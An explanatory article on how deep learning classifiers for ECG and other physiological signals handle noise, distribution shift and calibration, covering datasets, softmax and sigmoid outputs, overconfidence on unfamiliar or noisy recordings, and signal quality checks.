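# Uncertainty in deep learning for ECG and other physiological signals: how confident predictions fail on noisy and abnormal recordings

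## Physiological signals and the networks that classify them

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity over time through electrodes on the skin. Doctors use it to detect abnormal rhythms, heart attacks and faults in the heart's electrical conduction. Reading one well takes long training, and ECG machines have for years included software that offers a preliminary interpretation. Over the past decade, research on such software has moved largely to deep learning, in which a neural network with many layers learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into diagnoses. The network also gives each diagnosis a probability, which can be very inaccurate even when most of the diagnoses are right. This risk grows when a recording is noisy or shows a disease absent from the training examples.

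### What the signals record

Each normal heartbeat produces three main features on an ECG. The P wave is a small bump that appears as the electrical impulse spreads through the atria, the heart's upper chambers. The QRS complex is a tall, narrow spike that appears as the ventricles, the large lower chambers, activate; in adults it normally lasts 80 to 100 milliseconds. The T wave is broader and lower, and marks the ventricles' electrical recovery. Cardiologists also measure the intervals between these features, especially the PR interval, which runs from the start of the P wave to the start of the QRS complex and shows how long the impulse takes to travel from the atria to the ventricles.

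A lead measures this activity as the voltage between two points on the body, or between one point and the average of several. The standard hospital ECG uses ten electrodes to produce twelve leads and usually runs for ten seconds. A smartwatch typically has two electrodes and gives a single lead, in effect from arm to arm. One lead is often enough to judge the rhythm, but it can show no sign of a heart attack, because damage to one wall of the heart may alter only the leads that face it.

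Photoplethysmography (PPG), the method behind the green light on the back of a watch, shines light into the skin and measures how much comes back, which changes as each pulse of blood passes. PPG gives the timing of the beats but has no P wave or QRS complex, so it gives only indirect evidence of what the atria are doing. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's voltages at the scalp, which are far weaker than the heart's. Doctors use EEG to diagnose seizures and sleep disorders and to monitor the depth of anaesthesia.

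### Noise

Electrodes pick up more than the heart's signal. Breathing and slow movement make the whole trace drift up and down (baseline wander). Tense or shivering muscles add fast, irregular noise. When an electrode shifts on the skin, the trace jumps, sometimes in a shape that resembles a heartbeat. Mains wiring adds a steady oscillation at 50 or 60 Hz (powerline interference), and a loose lead produces a flat line or a meaningless trace.

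Such faults are common even in hospital recordings. For *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* (2020), Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues had a technical expert inspect all 21,837 ECGs in a collection from Germany's national metrology institute. The expert marked steady noise in 14.94% of them, baseline drift in 7.36%, bursts of noise in 2.81% and electrode problems in 0.14%, and noted none of these faults in 77.01%. Most of those patients were presumably lying still, so recordings from a watch on a moving wrist will be worse.

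### Labels and datasets

Atrial fibrillation (AF), in which the atria quiver instead of contracting, is probably the best-studied abnormality. The P waves disappear, and the QRS complexes come at irregular intervals. *ABMA*, a 2026 framework for classifying 12-lead ECGs, checks for both signs by measuring how much the interval changes from one beat to the next and looking for a short or absent PR interval. Neither sign is foolproof, because muscle noise can hide a P wave and a few premature beats can make an otherwise regular rhythm look irregular.

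Other common labels are premature beats, first-degree atrioventricular (AV) block and bundle branch block. First-degree AV block means that the PR interval is too long. Bundle branch block widens the QRS complex because one side of the ventricles gets the impulse late. Changes in the ST segment, the stretch between the QRS complex and the T wave, can be a sign of a heart attack or a poor blood supply.

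Much of the published work draws on a small stock of public datasets, among them these four.

| Dataset | Recordings | Leads and length | Samples per second | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT-BIH Arrhythmia | 48, from 47 people | 2 leads, about 30 minutes | 360 | About 110,000 individual beats |
| PTB-XL | 21,837, from 18,885 patients | 12 leads, 10 seconds | 500 | 71 possible statements, often several per recording |
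| CPSC 2018 | 6,877 | 12 leads, 6 to 60 seconds | 500 | 9 classes, sometimes two or three per recording |
| Georgia | 10,344 | 12 leads, 10 seconds | 500 | Diagnosis codes, one or more per recording |

The oldest of them, the MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database, comes from a Boston hospital in the 1970s. Moody and Mark (2005), in *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database*, explain that 25 of the 48 recordings were chosen because they contain uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias, so the database should not be used to estimate disease rates. It is still popular, and *State-of-the-Art Deep Learning Methods on Electrocardiogram Data*, a 2022 review, found it in 55 of 230 studies. In PTB-XL, which Wagner and colleagues described, up to two cardiologists labelled each recording. The current release is slightly smaller than the one they described, with 21,799 ECGs from 18,869 patients according to *ECG-image-database*,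 a collection of ECG images built partly from PTB-XL.

The CPSC 2018 database comes from eleven Chinese hospitals, and the Georgia database comes from the southeastern United States. Both were part of the training data for the 2020 PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge. Its organisers, Perez Alday, Gu and colleagues (2022), warned entrants in *Classification of 12-lead ECGs* to expect some wrong or debatable labels in every database. A network's measured accuracy is therefore its agreement with imperfect labels.

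### One recording, from voltage to probability

A ten-second 12-lead ECG sampled 500 times a second contains 5,000 numbers per lead, or 60,000 in total. *Practical Lessons on 12-Lead ECG Classification* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which compared the 41 ranked entries to the 2020 contest, lists the usual steps for preparing these numbers before they enter a network.

Resampling converts recordings from different machines to the same sampling rate. Without it, the same QRS complex could span twice as many samples on one device as on another, and a network trained on one width would have to process the other. Cutting recordings or padding them with zeros then makes them all the same length.

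Filtering comes next, usually with a band-pass filter, which keeps a range of frequencies and suppresses the rest. Hong and colleagues put the main content of the P wave at 0.67 to 5 cycles a second, the T wave at 1 to 7 and the QRS complex at 10 to 50. Most baseline wander is slower than any of these, so a filter can remove it with little effect on the waves. Muscle noise is harder to remove because much of it lies in the same range as the QRS complex, so a filter strong enough to remove it also blunts the spikes. Finally, normalisation rescales the voltages, for instance to a range from −1 to 1. This makes recordings comparable but can discard absolute voltage, which cardiologists use as a sign of an enlarged heart.

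The prepared recording enters a one-dimensional convolutional network. *Lightweight Deep Learning Architecture for Multi-Lead ECG Arrhythmia Detection* (Elsheikhy, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small one, though its inputs were two-second pieces. Its first layer has 16 filters, each 21 samples wide. A filter has one weight per sample for each lead, so with twelve leads it has 252 weights, plus an offset. It slides along the signal, and at every position it multiplies the samples by its weights and adds up the results across all leads. The output is large wherever the signal resembles the filter's pattern, such as a steep upstroke, and the network sets negative outputs to zero.

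An averaging step then halves the length, and three more layers, with 32, 64 and 128 filters, repeat the process on the previous layer's output. Between layers, an attention module scales each filter's output up or down based on the whole recording. For the ten-second ECG, the length shrinks from 5,000 to 2,500, then 1,250, then 625. A final average over time leaves 128 numbers, one for each filter in the fourth layer.

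Ignoring attention, a filter in that fourth layer covers 383 samples of the signal, or about 0.77 seconds at this sampling rate, which is roughly one heartbeat. That is long enough to capture the shape of a beat, but AF also shows in the spacing of several beats. This is one reason why networks for longer recordings tend to have many more layers.

Two ordinary layers turn the 128 numbers into logits, the network's raw scores for each class before conversion into probabilities. During training, an algorithm adjusts all the weights in small steps to raise the probability of the correct label.

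### Softmax and sigmoid outputs

Elsheikhy and colleagues finish with softmax, which makes the classes compete. If *z*ₖ is the logit for class *k*, its probability is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over all classes. Suppose the logits are 1.0 for normal rhythm, 4.0 for AF and 0.5 for any other rhythm. The probabilities come out at 4.6%, 92.6% and 2.8%. They always add up to 100%, and only the differences between logits matter: add ten to all three and nothing changes.

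That suits a question with exactly one right answer, but patients often have more than one condition. Wagner and colleagues count 5,158 PTB-XL recordings, or 24%, that fall into two or more of the dataset's five broad diagnostic groups. The remedy is a sigmoid output for each diagnosis, *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which treats the diagnosis as a separate yes/no question and does not depend on the other logits.

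Perez Alday and colleagues gave contest entrants a sample output with nine diagnoses, in which AF has a probability of 90% and first-degree AV block 60%. If the logits behind those nine probabilities went through softmax instead of independent sigmoids, AF would drop to 73% and AV block to 12%. The two diagnoses rarely belong together in a ten-second strip, because first-degree AV block means a long PR interval and AF leaves no P wave from which to measure one. Independent outputs have no built-in rule against such a pair. Even so, Hong and colleagues found them in 59% of the contest entries and in all of the top ten.

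### ECG classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Networks have matched cardiologists on particular tasks for years. In 2022, Hong and colleagues cited several such results, including Hannun's from 2019, and noted that most of the networks covered only a small fraction of arrhythmias because their datasets did.

Very high accuracy figures are also common and need scrutiny. Elsheikhy and colleagues report 99.18% accuracy on MIT-BIH with five classes of heartbeat. They cut the half-hour recordings into two-second pieces, shuffled them, and then divided them into training, validation and test sets. They describe no separation by patient. Nearly every test piece must therefore have had close neighbours from the same recording in the training set, which makes the reported accuracy a poor guide to how the network would perform on new patients. Moody and Mark advise keeping even two whole recordings from the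 same person on the same side of the split.

The main change of the past two years is the foundation model, a network trained once on a very large collection of recordings and then adapted to many tasks. *PACE-ECG* (2026) motivates this approach by noting that expert labels are scarce and expensive, and that data differ between populations, institutions and recording systems. Most of these models are first trained without diagnostic labels, and *FOUND-AF* (2026), which compares such models on AF, describes several methods for this training. Early studies used contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match two altered copies of the same recording and to tell them apart from other recordings. Three later models are trained with part of the trace hidden. ST-MEM learns to reconstruct the missing signal, HuBERT-ECG learns to predict which cluster of similar segments it belongs to, and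 ECG-JEPA learns to predict the network's own internal summary of it.

Models are now pretrained on far more ECGs than before. *ECG Foundation Models and Medical LLMs for Agentic Cardiovascular Intelligence* (2026) reports that HuBERT-ECG was trained on 9.1 million ECGs and ECGFounder on 10.77 million from 1.82 million patients. ECGFounder's training set is about 500 times the size of PTB-XL. ECGFounder learned from labels, but according to *MS-ECG-FM* (2026) these came from an ECG machine's analysis program, so they may well include the program's mistakes. Researchers commonly adapt such pretrained models by training them further on a smaller labelled set. *Towards Automated Diagnosis of Inherited Arrhythmias* (2026), for example, updated every weight of four pretrained models for 100 passes through the data. Pretraining gives the classifier better features to start from, but the last step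 is usually still to pass logits through a softmax or a sigmoid, as in the small network above.

### The vocabulary of uncertainty

Confidence is the probability a classifier gives to the answer it reports. For example, if a yes/no classifier gives AF a probability of 0.2 and reports "no AF", its confidence in that answer is 0.8. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, uses the word more broadly, for any score that increases with the chance that the answer is correct.

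Calibration is how closely a network's confidence matches how often it is right. If a network is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the recordings it labels as AF with a confidence of about 0.9 really show AF. Valdenegro-Toro stresses that a single recording cannot reveal calibration. Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy takes a large set of recordings, and researchers usually report it as the expected calibration error (ECE). Calibration alone is easy to achieve, even for a program that never detects AF. AF appears in 1,514 of the 21,837 PTB-XL recordings, so a program that answered "no AF" every time with a confidence of 93% would be almost perfectly calibrated on that dataset.

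AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a network gives scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two recordings with atrial fibrillation (AF), and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 to three without it. There are six pairs of one AF and one non-AF recording, and the AF recording scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 0.83. Halving all the scores changes every stated probability but leaves the AUROC at 0.83. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of good calibration.

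Aleatoric uncertainty comes from features of the recording itself, such as noise or ambiguity, so more training data would not remove it. If muscle noise covers every P wave in a strip, the strip stays ambiguous however many ECGs the network was trained on, and only a new recording would help. Human readers' doubt about a recording is also included. PTB-XL preserves some of this doubt because Wagner and colleagues converted the cardiologists' wording into percentages: 15% for "cannot rule out", 50% for "probably", and 100% for "consistent with".

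Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and additional relevant data could reduce it. PTB-XL contains just 14 recordings of second-degree AV block, in which some impulses never reach the ventricles. A network trained on PTB-XL therefore has very few examples of the condition to learn from, and a few thousand more would probably help a great deal.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The PTB-XL recordings come from one manufacturer's machines and date from 1989 to 1996, so almost any use today of a model trained on them involves some shift. The signal may change because it comes from a new device or has one lead instead of twelve. The mix of patients may also change. For example, 7% of PTB-XL recordings show AF, far more than one would expect among young smartwatch owners.

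An out-of-distribution (OOD) recording is of a kind absent from the training data. The difference may come from noise, disease, the device or the population. For example, ventricular tachycardia, a fast and dangerous rhythm that starts in the ventricles, is not among the 71 PTB-XL statements, so a network with only those outputs will give it some other label or none. Valdenegro-Toro distinguishes far OOD cases, which look nothing like the training data and are easy to detect, from near ones, which are easy to confuse with it. The flat line from a detached electrode is a far case, while a rare disease that alters one segment of an otherwise ordinary beat is a near one. Hong and colleagues found that none of the 41 contest entries made provision for unknown classes or unseen patients.

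## Why a network can be confident and wrong

A classifier that has no way to handle unknown classes picks one of its known classes even when none is correct. The usual design doesn't force its confidence down in such cases, and several factors can raise it.

### A fixed list of answers

Suppose a softmax network can classify recordings only as normal rhythm, AF or bundle branch block, and it receives a recording of ventricular tachycardia. The three probabilities still add up to 100%, although none of the classes is correct. The QRS complexes in ventricular tachycardia are wide, as they are in bundle branch block, so the logit for bundle branch block may well be the highest. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a recording that fits bundle branch block poorly, and the other two classes even worse, can get the same probabilities as a textbook example of bundle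 branch block.

When a recording shows a disease that was absent from the training data, the network's sigmoid outputs can all stay low. This avoids naming the wrong disease, but the result looks just like the output for a healthy heart, and each low probability is a confident prediction that the corresponding disease is absent.

Rhythms missing from the training data do less harm when a network only has to make a broad distinction. Lim, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Sensor-Free Shockable Rhythm Classification During CPR Using the Existing ECG Channel*, trained networks for public defibrillators to detect, during chest compressions, whether a shock can treat a patient's rhythm. Of the 392 test patients with non-shockable rhythms, 113 fell into categories that the training data lacked. With compression noise as powerful as the ECG, the system still correctly withheld the shock in more than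 91% of tests for each of those categories. A network that had to identify the specific rhythm would have had no correct label for many of these patients.

### How larger logits raise confidence

If a network outputs logits of 2 for normal rhythm, 1 for AF and 0 for any other rhythm, softmax gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying all three logits by three gives 6, 3 and 0, and the probabilities become 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002. The order of the classes is the same and the recording contains no new evidence, but the odds of normal rhythm against AF have risen from about 3 to 1 to about 20 to 1.

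Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so measuring it cannot reveal inflated confidence. The inflation can come from an input far outside the range of the training data or from the training itself.

### Inputs far from the training data

The small ECG network described earlier sets negative filter outputs to zero. Units that do this are called rectified linear units (ReLUs), and they make a network piecewise linear. For any recording, some units are on and the rest are off. As long as this pattern stays the same, each logit is a weighted sum of the samples plus a constant. The number of patterns is finite, and each applies in its own region of the space of possible recordings.

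Imagine multiplying every sample of a recording *x* by an ever larger number α. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the scaled recording eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, each logit is α times a fixed number, plus a constant, so the gaps between the logits grow in proportion to α. Their theorem follows: for almost every *x*, and for any ε > 0, there is a scale α and a class *k* such that

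*p*ₖ(α*x*) ≥ 1 − ε.

As α goes to infinity, the probability of that class tends to 1.

The theorem has three conditions. The network must be piecewise linear, which covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLUs and ordinary pooling. No two classes may have identical weights on the input in any linear region; Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network that breaks this rule. The inputs must be free to grow without limit. When all three hold, refusing to answer below some confidence threshold does not help, and neither does temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same constant, because the gaps between logits outgrow any constant. By contrast, Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose units respond to the distance from stored training examples, gives nearly equal probabilities to all classes far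 from the data.

For ECGs, the most important condition of the theorem is that inputs can grow without limit. If the software rescales each recording to a standard height, multiplying the voltages by α does not change what the network receives. The attention module in the network of Elsheikhy and colleagues also breaks the piecewise linear condition, because it multiplies one function of the recording by another. A rare disease usually produces a trace of ordinary height, close to the training data, whereas the theorem concerns inputs very far from that data. The theorem therefore explains high confidence on absurd inputs much better than high confidence on unfamiliar patients.

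### Training past the point of correct answers

The usual training loss for a recording is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the correct label. The loss is 0.105 when *p* is 0.9 and 0.010 when *p* is 0.99. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) explained in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that a network that already classifies almost all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by raising its confidence. Larger weights raise confidence by enlarging the logits.

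Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. Late in training, accuracy on the training photographs had levelled off. On the test photographs, the share of wrong answers still fell from 29% to 27%, but the loss rose because the network's probabilities got worse. In a comparable network, average confidence was well above accuracy, while the two nearly matched in a five-layer network designed in 1998. Guo and colleagues linked this mismatch to greater depth and width and to weaker penalties on large weights, but they did not claim to have shown causation.

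A model can be overconfident without memorising its training data. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), even logistic regression, a simple model with one weight per input, is inherently overconfident when data are plentiful and parameters few. Large networks can also be underconfident. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared older and newer image classifiers and found the newer ones underconfident on photographs like those in their training data. One of these, ConvNeXt, was more accurate than the older Vision Transformer (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a higher expected calibration error (0.094 against 0.038).

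When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the photographs, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy. This made the older networks more overconfident, but it partly cancelled the newer networks' underconfidence, so their ECE went down. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) had already described this effect, and found that once temperature scaling had removed each network's general over- or underconfidence, corruption worsened calibration for all of them. The newer networks therefore seem robust at least partly because their initial underconfidence offsets the rise in confidence under corruption.

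None of this evidence comes from ECGs, and it may not carry over to them. On four sets of medical images, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks were better calibrated than transformers, whether the design was old or new. They had not seen this pattern in the photographs. Developers of a new ECG model have to measure whether it is over- or underconfident.

### Preprocessing that enlarges noise

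Many ECG pipelines rescale each piece of signal by its own spread. *Hybrid and advanced convolution techniques*, which classifies single heartbeats, uses a typical formula:

new value = (*x* − μ) / (σ + 10⁻⁸),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that segment. The tiny added constant prevents division by zero when a trace is perfectly flat. A real flat trace always carries a little noise, though, and the constant is far too small to hold that noise down. A segment whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.005 millivolts comes out with a standard deviation of 1, exactly like a segment full of normal heartbeats. After this step the network has no direct way to tell that one of them was nearly empty.

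Lim and colleagues measured the effect of normalisation in a defibrillator. In asystole the heart has no electrical activity, and a shock does not help. In ventricular fibrillation the ventricles quiver, and a shock can save the patient. The asystole recordings had a median standard deviation of 0.0055 millivolts, about 45 times smaller than in normal rhythm, but after normalisation they looked much like ventricular fibrillation. The team then gave the network one extra number, the logarithm of the standard deviation before normalisation. The share of asystole cases in which the system correctly withheld a shock rose from 63.5% to 89.3%, and detection of ventricular fibrillation hardly changed. The mechanism is clear, but the size of the gain is very uncertain because only nine test patients had asystole.

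Developers still normalise because signal gain differs between databases. *HeartBeatAI* (2026) therefore rescales each of the twelve leads separately, so a single detached lead can look as large as the other eleven. Losing the absolute voltage can also make models less accurate. In *Exploring Best Practices for ECG Pre-Processing in Machine Learning* (2023), all three tested models detected left ventricular hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, better without normalisation. Rescaling over a longer period partly solves these problems. *SLEEPYLAND* (Dei Rossi, Metaldi and colleagues, 2025) scales each channel of a sleep recording once per person, which keeps a quiet minute quiet relative to the rest of the night, although a channel that was dead all night would still be enlarged.

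Software that cleans a signal can add waves that were never there. In earlier work, Lim and colleagues used one network to reconstruct a clean ECG from a trace full of noise from chest compressions, and another to classify the result. The reconstruction added organised-looking waves to asystole, so the classifier did worse on it. Confidence computed from a reconstructed trace does not account for uncertainty in the reconstruction.

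### Noise that imitates disease

Some noise resembles the signs a network has learned to detect. A PPG network detects AF from irregular spacing between pulses and variation in their shape. Arm movement also changes the shape of the pulses, and *Towards Trustworthy Atrial Fibrillation Classification From Wearables Data* (Bench, Strodthoff and colleagues, 2024) warns that the result is easy to mistake for an arrhythmia. The network has correctly learned that irregular pulses suggest AF, and the corrupted signal really is irregular, so the network can be confident and wrong without any defect in softmax or training. In one pulse-signal experiment, covered in the section on abstention, added noise multiplied the false alarms.

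Chest compressions cause a similar problem. A rescuer pushes 100 to 120 times a minute, which adds a strong signal to the ECG at about 1.7 to 2 cycles a second and at multiples of that frequency. Lim and colleagues point out that these frequencies overlap substantially with those of ventricular fibrillation, so a filter that removes the compression signal also removes part of the fibrillation.

Noise can also hide disease by covering the small waves that would reveal it. Training on noisy examples should help with both errors, provided the noise resembles what the device will record. But when noise and disease produce the same trace, telling them apart requires a second source of information, such as a motion sensor or another lead.

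### When uncertainty rises as it should

Networks do give middling probabilities in one important situation, which is when similar training recordings carry different labels. Suppose a hundred recordings look almost alike, and cardiologists have labelled 60 of them AF. A network that cannot tell them apart gives them all the same probability *p*, and its average loss is

−0.6 log *p* − 0.4 log(1 − *p*).

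This loss is lowest at *p* = 0.6. Training therefore favours calibrated probabilities wherever the data contain enough ambiguous cases, at least until the network starts to memorise individual recordings.

Ambiguous recordings are common. A noisy strip may be compatible with two rhythms, and a PR interval may fall within a few milliseconds of the limit for first-degree AV block. Experts also disagree when reading the same recording. *Bayesian uncertainty-aware deep learning with noisy labels* (2024) puts agreement between clinicians who read EEGs at around 60%, and cites a study that attributes most of the variation to different decision thresholds. Two neurologists can see the same waves but require different amounts of evidence to call a seizure.

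Sleep staging provides some of the best data on disagreement between scorers. Technicians divide a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second epochs, and label each one as wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three depths of non-REM sleep (N1, N2 and N3). In *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, Bakker, Ross and colleagues (2022) gathered 95 nights that 6, 9 or 12 people had scored. All six scorers agreed on 46% of epochs, all nine on 38% and all twelve on 32%. During one stretch of one night, six of the twelve chose mostly N3, four chose mostly N2 and two gave a mixture, but a majority vote would record only N3.

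Bakker and colleagues compared the spread of votes with the probabilities from an automatic scoring program. The intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 overall but only 0.72 to 0.74 for N1, the lightest sleep stage. Several of the researchers work for Philips, which makes the program, but the test was fair in that the training data included none of the 95 nights. The training labels probably account for much of the program's success. They came from a pool of thirty experts, with at least three scorings of each night, so the program could learn from the experts' disagreements.

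Majority labels discard much of the information in expert disagreement. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum* (2022), 124 raters sorted EEG segments into six patterns. Two raters agreed 52% of the time on average, and the researchers treated the most common answer as correct. If 60% of experts would call each of a hundred similar segments a seizure, a vote among many raters would label most of them "seizure", so the network would learn a probability well above 0.6.

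Disagreement between networks can also point to disputed epochs. Dei Rossi and colleagues used it to predict where five physicians differed on 80 nights that all five had scored, with an AUROC of 0.83. *Retrospective validation of automatic sleep analysis with grey areas model* found only a partial match between a model's uncertain epochs and those on which ten human scorers were most divided. The model identified 54 to 61% of the disputed epochs, but it marked a median of 10.3% of each night as uncertain, compared with 2.4% for the humans.

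### A test of uncertainty far from the data

All these ambiguous cases lie within the training data, where the loss can shape the probabilities, but it has no direct influence on predictions outside that data. In *Calibrated and uncertain*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested such predictions using artificial data, for which they knew the true probability of each class at every point.

Each data point had two features, like coordinates on a map, and belonged to one of two classes. The classes overlapped around the centre and thinned out with distance. In the first of two main datasets, the average distance from the centre was 10 for one class and 18 for the other. The researchers trained six methods on 250 to 10,000 points. Four used neural networks: an ordinary deep ensemble, an ensemble with a modified loss, Monte Carlo dropout, and evidential deep learning, in which a single network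 outputs a distribution over possible probabilities. The other two were statistical models, a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture. Each method gave a class probability and an uncertainty, defined as the standard deviation of that probability. The test points included one set 80 to 120 from the centre and another 700 to 1,000 away.

Near the centre, all six methods were reasonably well calibrated. Far from the centre, the ReLU neural networks mostly gave extreme probabilities with about zero uncertainty, and more training data did not change this. The Gaussian process stayed near 0.5 with high uncertainty. The Dirichlet process mixture also kept its uncertainty high, but its probabilities drifted towards 1 as the training set grew. Grefsrud and colleagues suspect this drift was a numerical error.

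The ensemble's near-zero uncertainty follows from the behaviour Hein and colleagues described. If every network becomes almost certain of the same class, their predictions barely differ, so the measured uncertainty is close to zero. Replacing the ReLUs with tanh units, whose output is bounded, sometimes raised the uncertainty far from the data without reducing accuracy. Changing the ReLU networks' settings helped mainly when the network had learned its original task badly.

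Cautious predictions can also be inaccurate. In the outer part of the second dataset, the networks' extreme probabilities matched the true frequencies almost perfectly, while the cautious Gaussian process had the larger error. The networks had almost no data there, so their match was luck, but it shows that a method that stays at 0.5 wherever data are scarce cannot also match the true frequencies everywhere.

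Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalising beyond their few datasets and methods. Their data had two features, whereas an ECG has thousands of samples, and normalisation limits how far a recording can lie from the training data. Even their nearer test set lay several times further out than the typical training point, so it resembles recordings from a broken electrode more than recordings of a rare disease. Still, the study shows that an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout can fail on a very simple problem, which is reason enough not to assume that such a method will give a warning on a hard one.

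### Three cases to keep apart

A network can be uncertain about a noisy recording, as it should be. *DeepArrhythmia* (2026) is a system that sends low-confidence ECG segments for further analysis. In tests with random noise and baseline drift, random noise had little effect on accuracy until its power exceeded about a sixteenth of the signal's. Noise also lowered confidence, so the system sent degraded segments for further analysis more often. However, this kind of random noise is a fairly easy test because it does not look like any particular arrhythmia.

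A network can also be confident when a recording is noisy. The final defibrillator system of Lim and colleagues advised a shock only if two networks each gave it a probability of at least 0.70. When compression noise was as powerful as the ECG, both networks still wrongly reached that threshold for asystole in roughly 9 to 13% of tests. The system uses disagreement between the networks to detect uncertainty, but in these cases they agreed.

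Finally, a network can be confident that an abnormal recording is normal. Bench (2026), in *Trustworthy deep domain adaptation for wearable photoplethysmography signal analysis*, sorted a PPG network's answers by entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when two classes have half each. In the lowest-entropy group, the network had answered "no AF" for every recording that showed AF. This held for the original signals, signals with added noise, and noisy signals that another network had cleaned. One possible reason is that the network was that certain only when it answered "no AF". Any AF recording in the group would then be an error, and many correct answers on healthy people could hide such errors in the overall calibration.

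AF made up 38% of this network's training examples. Earlier, Bench and colleagues had trained another AF network on the same data twice, from different random starting weights. The overall calibration error was almost the same both times, at 0.050 and 0.048, but calibration on the AF recordings alone differed considerably. A disease missing from the training data can cause the same kind of error on a clean trace, which a noise check would not flag. Such diseases have proved harder to detect than noise.

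## Checking whether a recording is good enough to classify

When a classifier is deployed, it should diagnose only recordings that have passed a quality check. How good a recording has to be depends on what it is used to assess. Noise that hides the P waves makes it impossible to measure a PR interval, but the same strip may still show whether the heartbeat is regular.

### Three grades of quality

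In *Brno University of Technology ECG Quality Database (BUT QDB)*, Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2020) graded the quality of 18 single-lead recordings, each at least 24 hours long, from 15 people who wore a small recorder during their ordinary activities.

| Class | What is visible | A question the signal can still answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P wave, QRS complex and T wave, all with reliable start and end points | Is the PR interval too long? |
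| 2 | Clear QRS complexes, but other points are unreliable | Are the beats irregular? |
| 3 | No reliable QRS complexes | None |

Three experts graded the signals and also supplied a consensus grade. They graded three recordings in full and two 20-minute stretches of each of the others, then added five poor stretches to increase the amount of noise. The share of each grade in the database therefore does not reflect how often a wearable produces an unusable signal. For PPG, which has fewer features to check, Nemcova, Smisek and colleagues (2024) used only two grades, good and poor.

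Even three quality grades are coarse. Firoozabadi, Gregg and Babaeizadeh made 3,193 noisy 12-lead ECGs and worked out how much noise each of several ECG measurements could tolerate. They warn that using a single threshold for all measurements may admit invalid results or discard valid ones.

### Ways to assign a grade

The simplest checks are fixed rules. Software can reject a trace that stays flat for several seconds, one that sits at the limit of the recorder's voltage range (saturation), or one with an implausible heart rate such as 400 beats a minute. *BenchECG and xECG* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for ECG foundation models, excluded recordings with missing values and those with both a variance above 10 and a peak beyond 15 millivolts. A QRS complex is usually one or two millivolts high, so such a high voltage limit removes gross faults but lets ordinary muscle noise through.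 Voltage rules must run before normalisation, which hides how small a trace was.

Another method runs two beat detectors that find QRS complexes in different ways and uses the share of beats on which they agree as a measure of quality. They mark the same beats on a clean trace, but noise tends to mislead them at different moments. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors During Daily Physical Activity* (2026) describes indices that combine this agreement with a check on the consistency of the intervals between beats, and notes that they may fail under severe motion. One likely reason is that both detectors can mistake a jump in the trace for a QRS complex. The interval check also needs care, because AF makes the intervals inconsistent even in a perfect signal.

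The third option is a network trained on expert grades. *Analysis of Autonomic Regulation in Cancer Survivors* cites one that reached 92.3% accuracy with three grades and 98.7% with two, on 87,888 ECG segments, but did less well across different populations. In *Deep learning method for ECG signal quality assessment*, Fleury, Dubois and colleagues trained a network on 200 two-lead recordings from Holter monitors, which patients wear for a day or more, and tested it on 1,850 five-second segments from 119 other recordings. They made the test harder by deliberately including many difficult cases, such as severe noise alongside premature beats.

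Their network kept 98.2% of the clean segments. Of the segments it classified as noisy, 97.4% were noisy, but its scores imply that about a fifth of all noisy segments got through as clean. It was also poor at grading the severity of the noise, which determines whether a noisy recording is usable at all. Its F1 score, which combines the share of a class that a model finds with the share of its detections that are correct, was 91.4% for clean segments, 79.4% for noisy ones with visible QRS complexes and 55.7% for uninterpretable ones.

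The extremes are much easier to separate. *Diffusion-Based Electrocardiography Noise Quantification via Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives each ten-second segment a learned noise score, and on the Brno recordings the scores for classes 1 and 3 barely overlapped. (Filters of this kind may also react to unseen disease, which the section on unfamiliar recordings takes up.)

When noise is rare, many of the recordings rejected by an accurate noise detector can be clean. *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System Using Deep Learning-based ECG Analysis* (2026) reports 99.05% accuracy for its noise detector, with precision and recall of about 99%. Together, these figures imply that roughly half the test segments were noisy. If only 3% of recordings were noisy and the error rates stayed the same, more than a fifth of the rejected recordings would be clean.

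### Where the check goes

The noise detector in *A Novel end-to-end Digital Health System* flags poor segments for exclusion or manual review before the arrhythmia analysis. Developers can test or replace a separate detector like this one without changing the classifier, and they can set its threshold to suit the diagnosis. The drawback is that the classifier never receives a recording the detector has wrongly rejected.

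Alternatively, the classifier can have an extra class for recordings that are too noisy to read. This takes only one model, but a softmax network treats the noisy class and the rhythms as mutually exclusive, even though a recording can be noisy and show AF at the same time.

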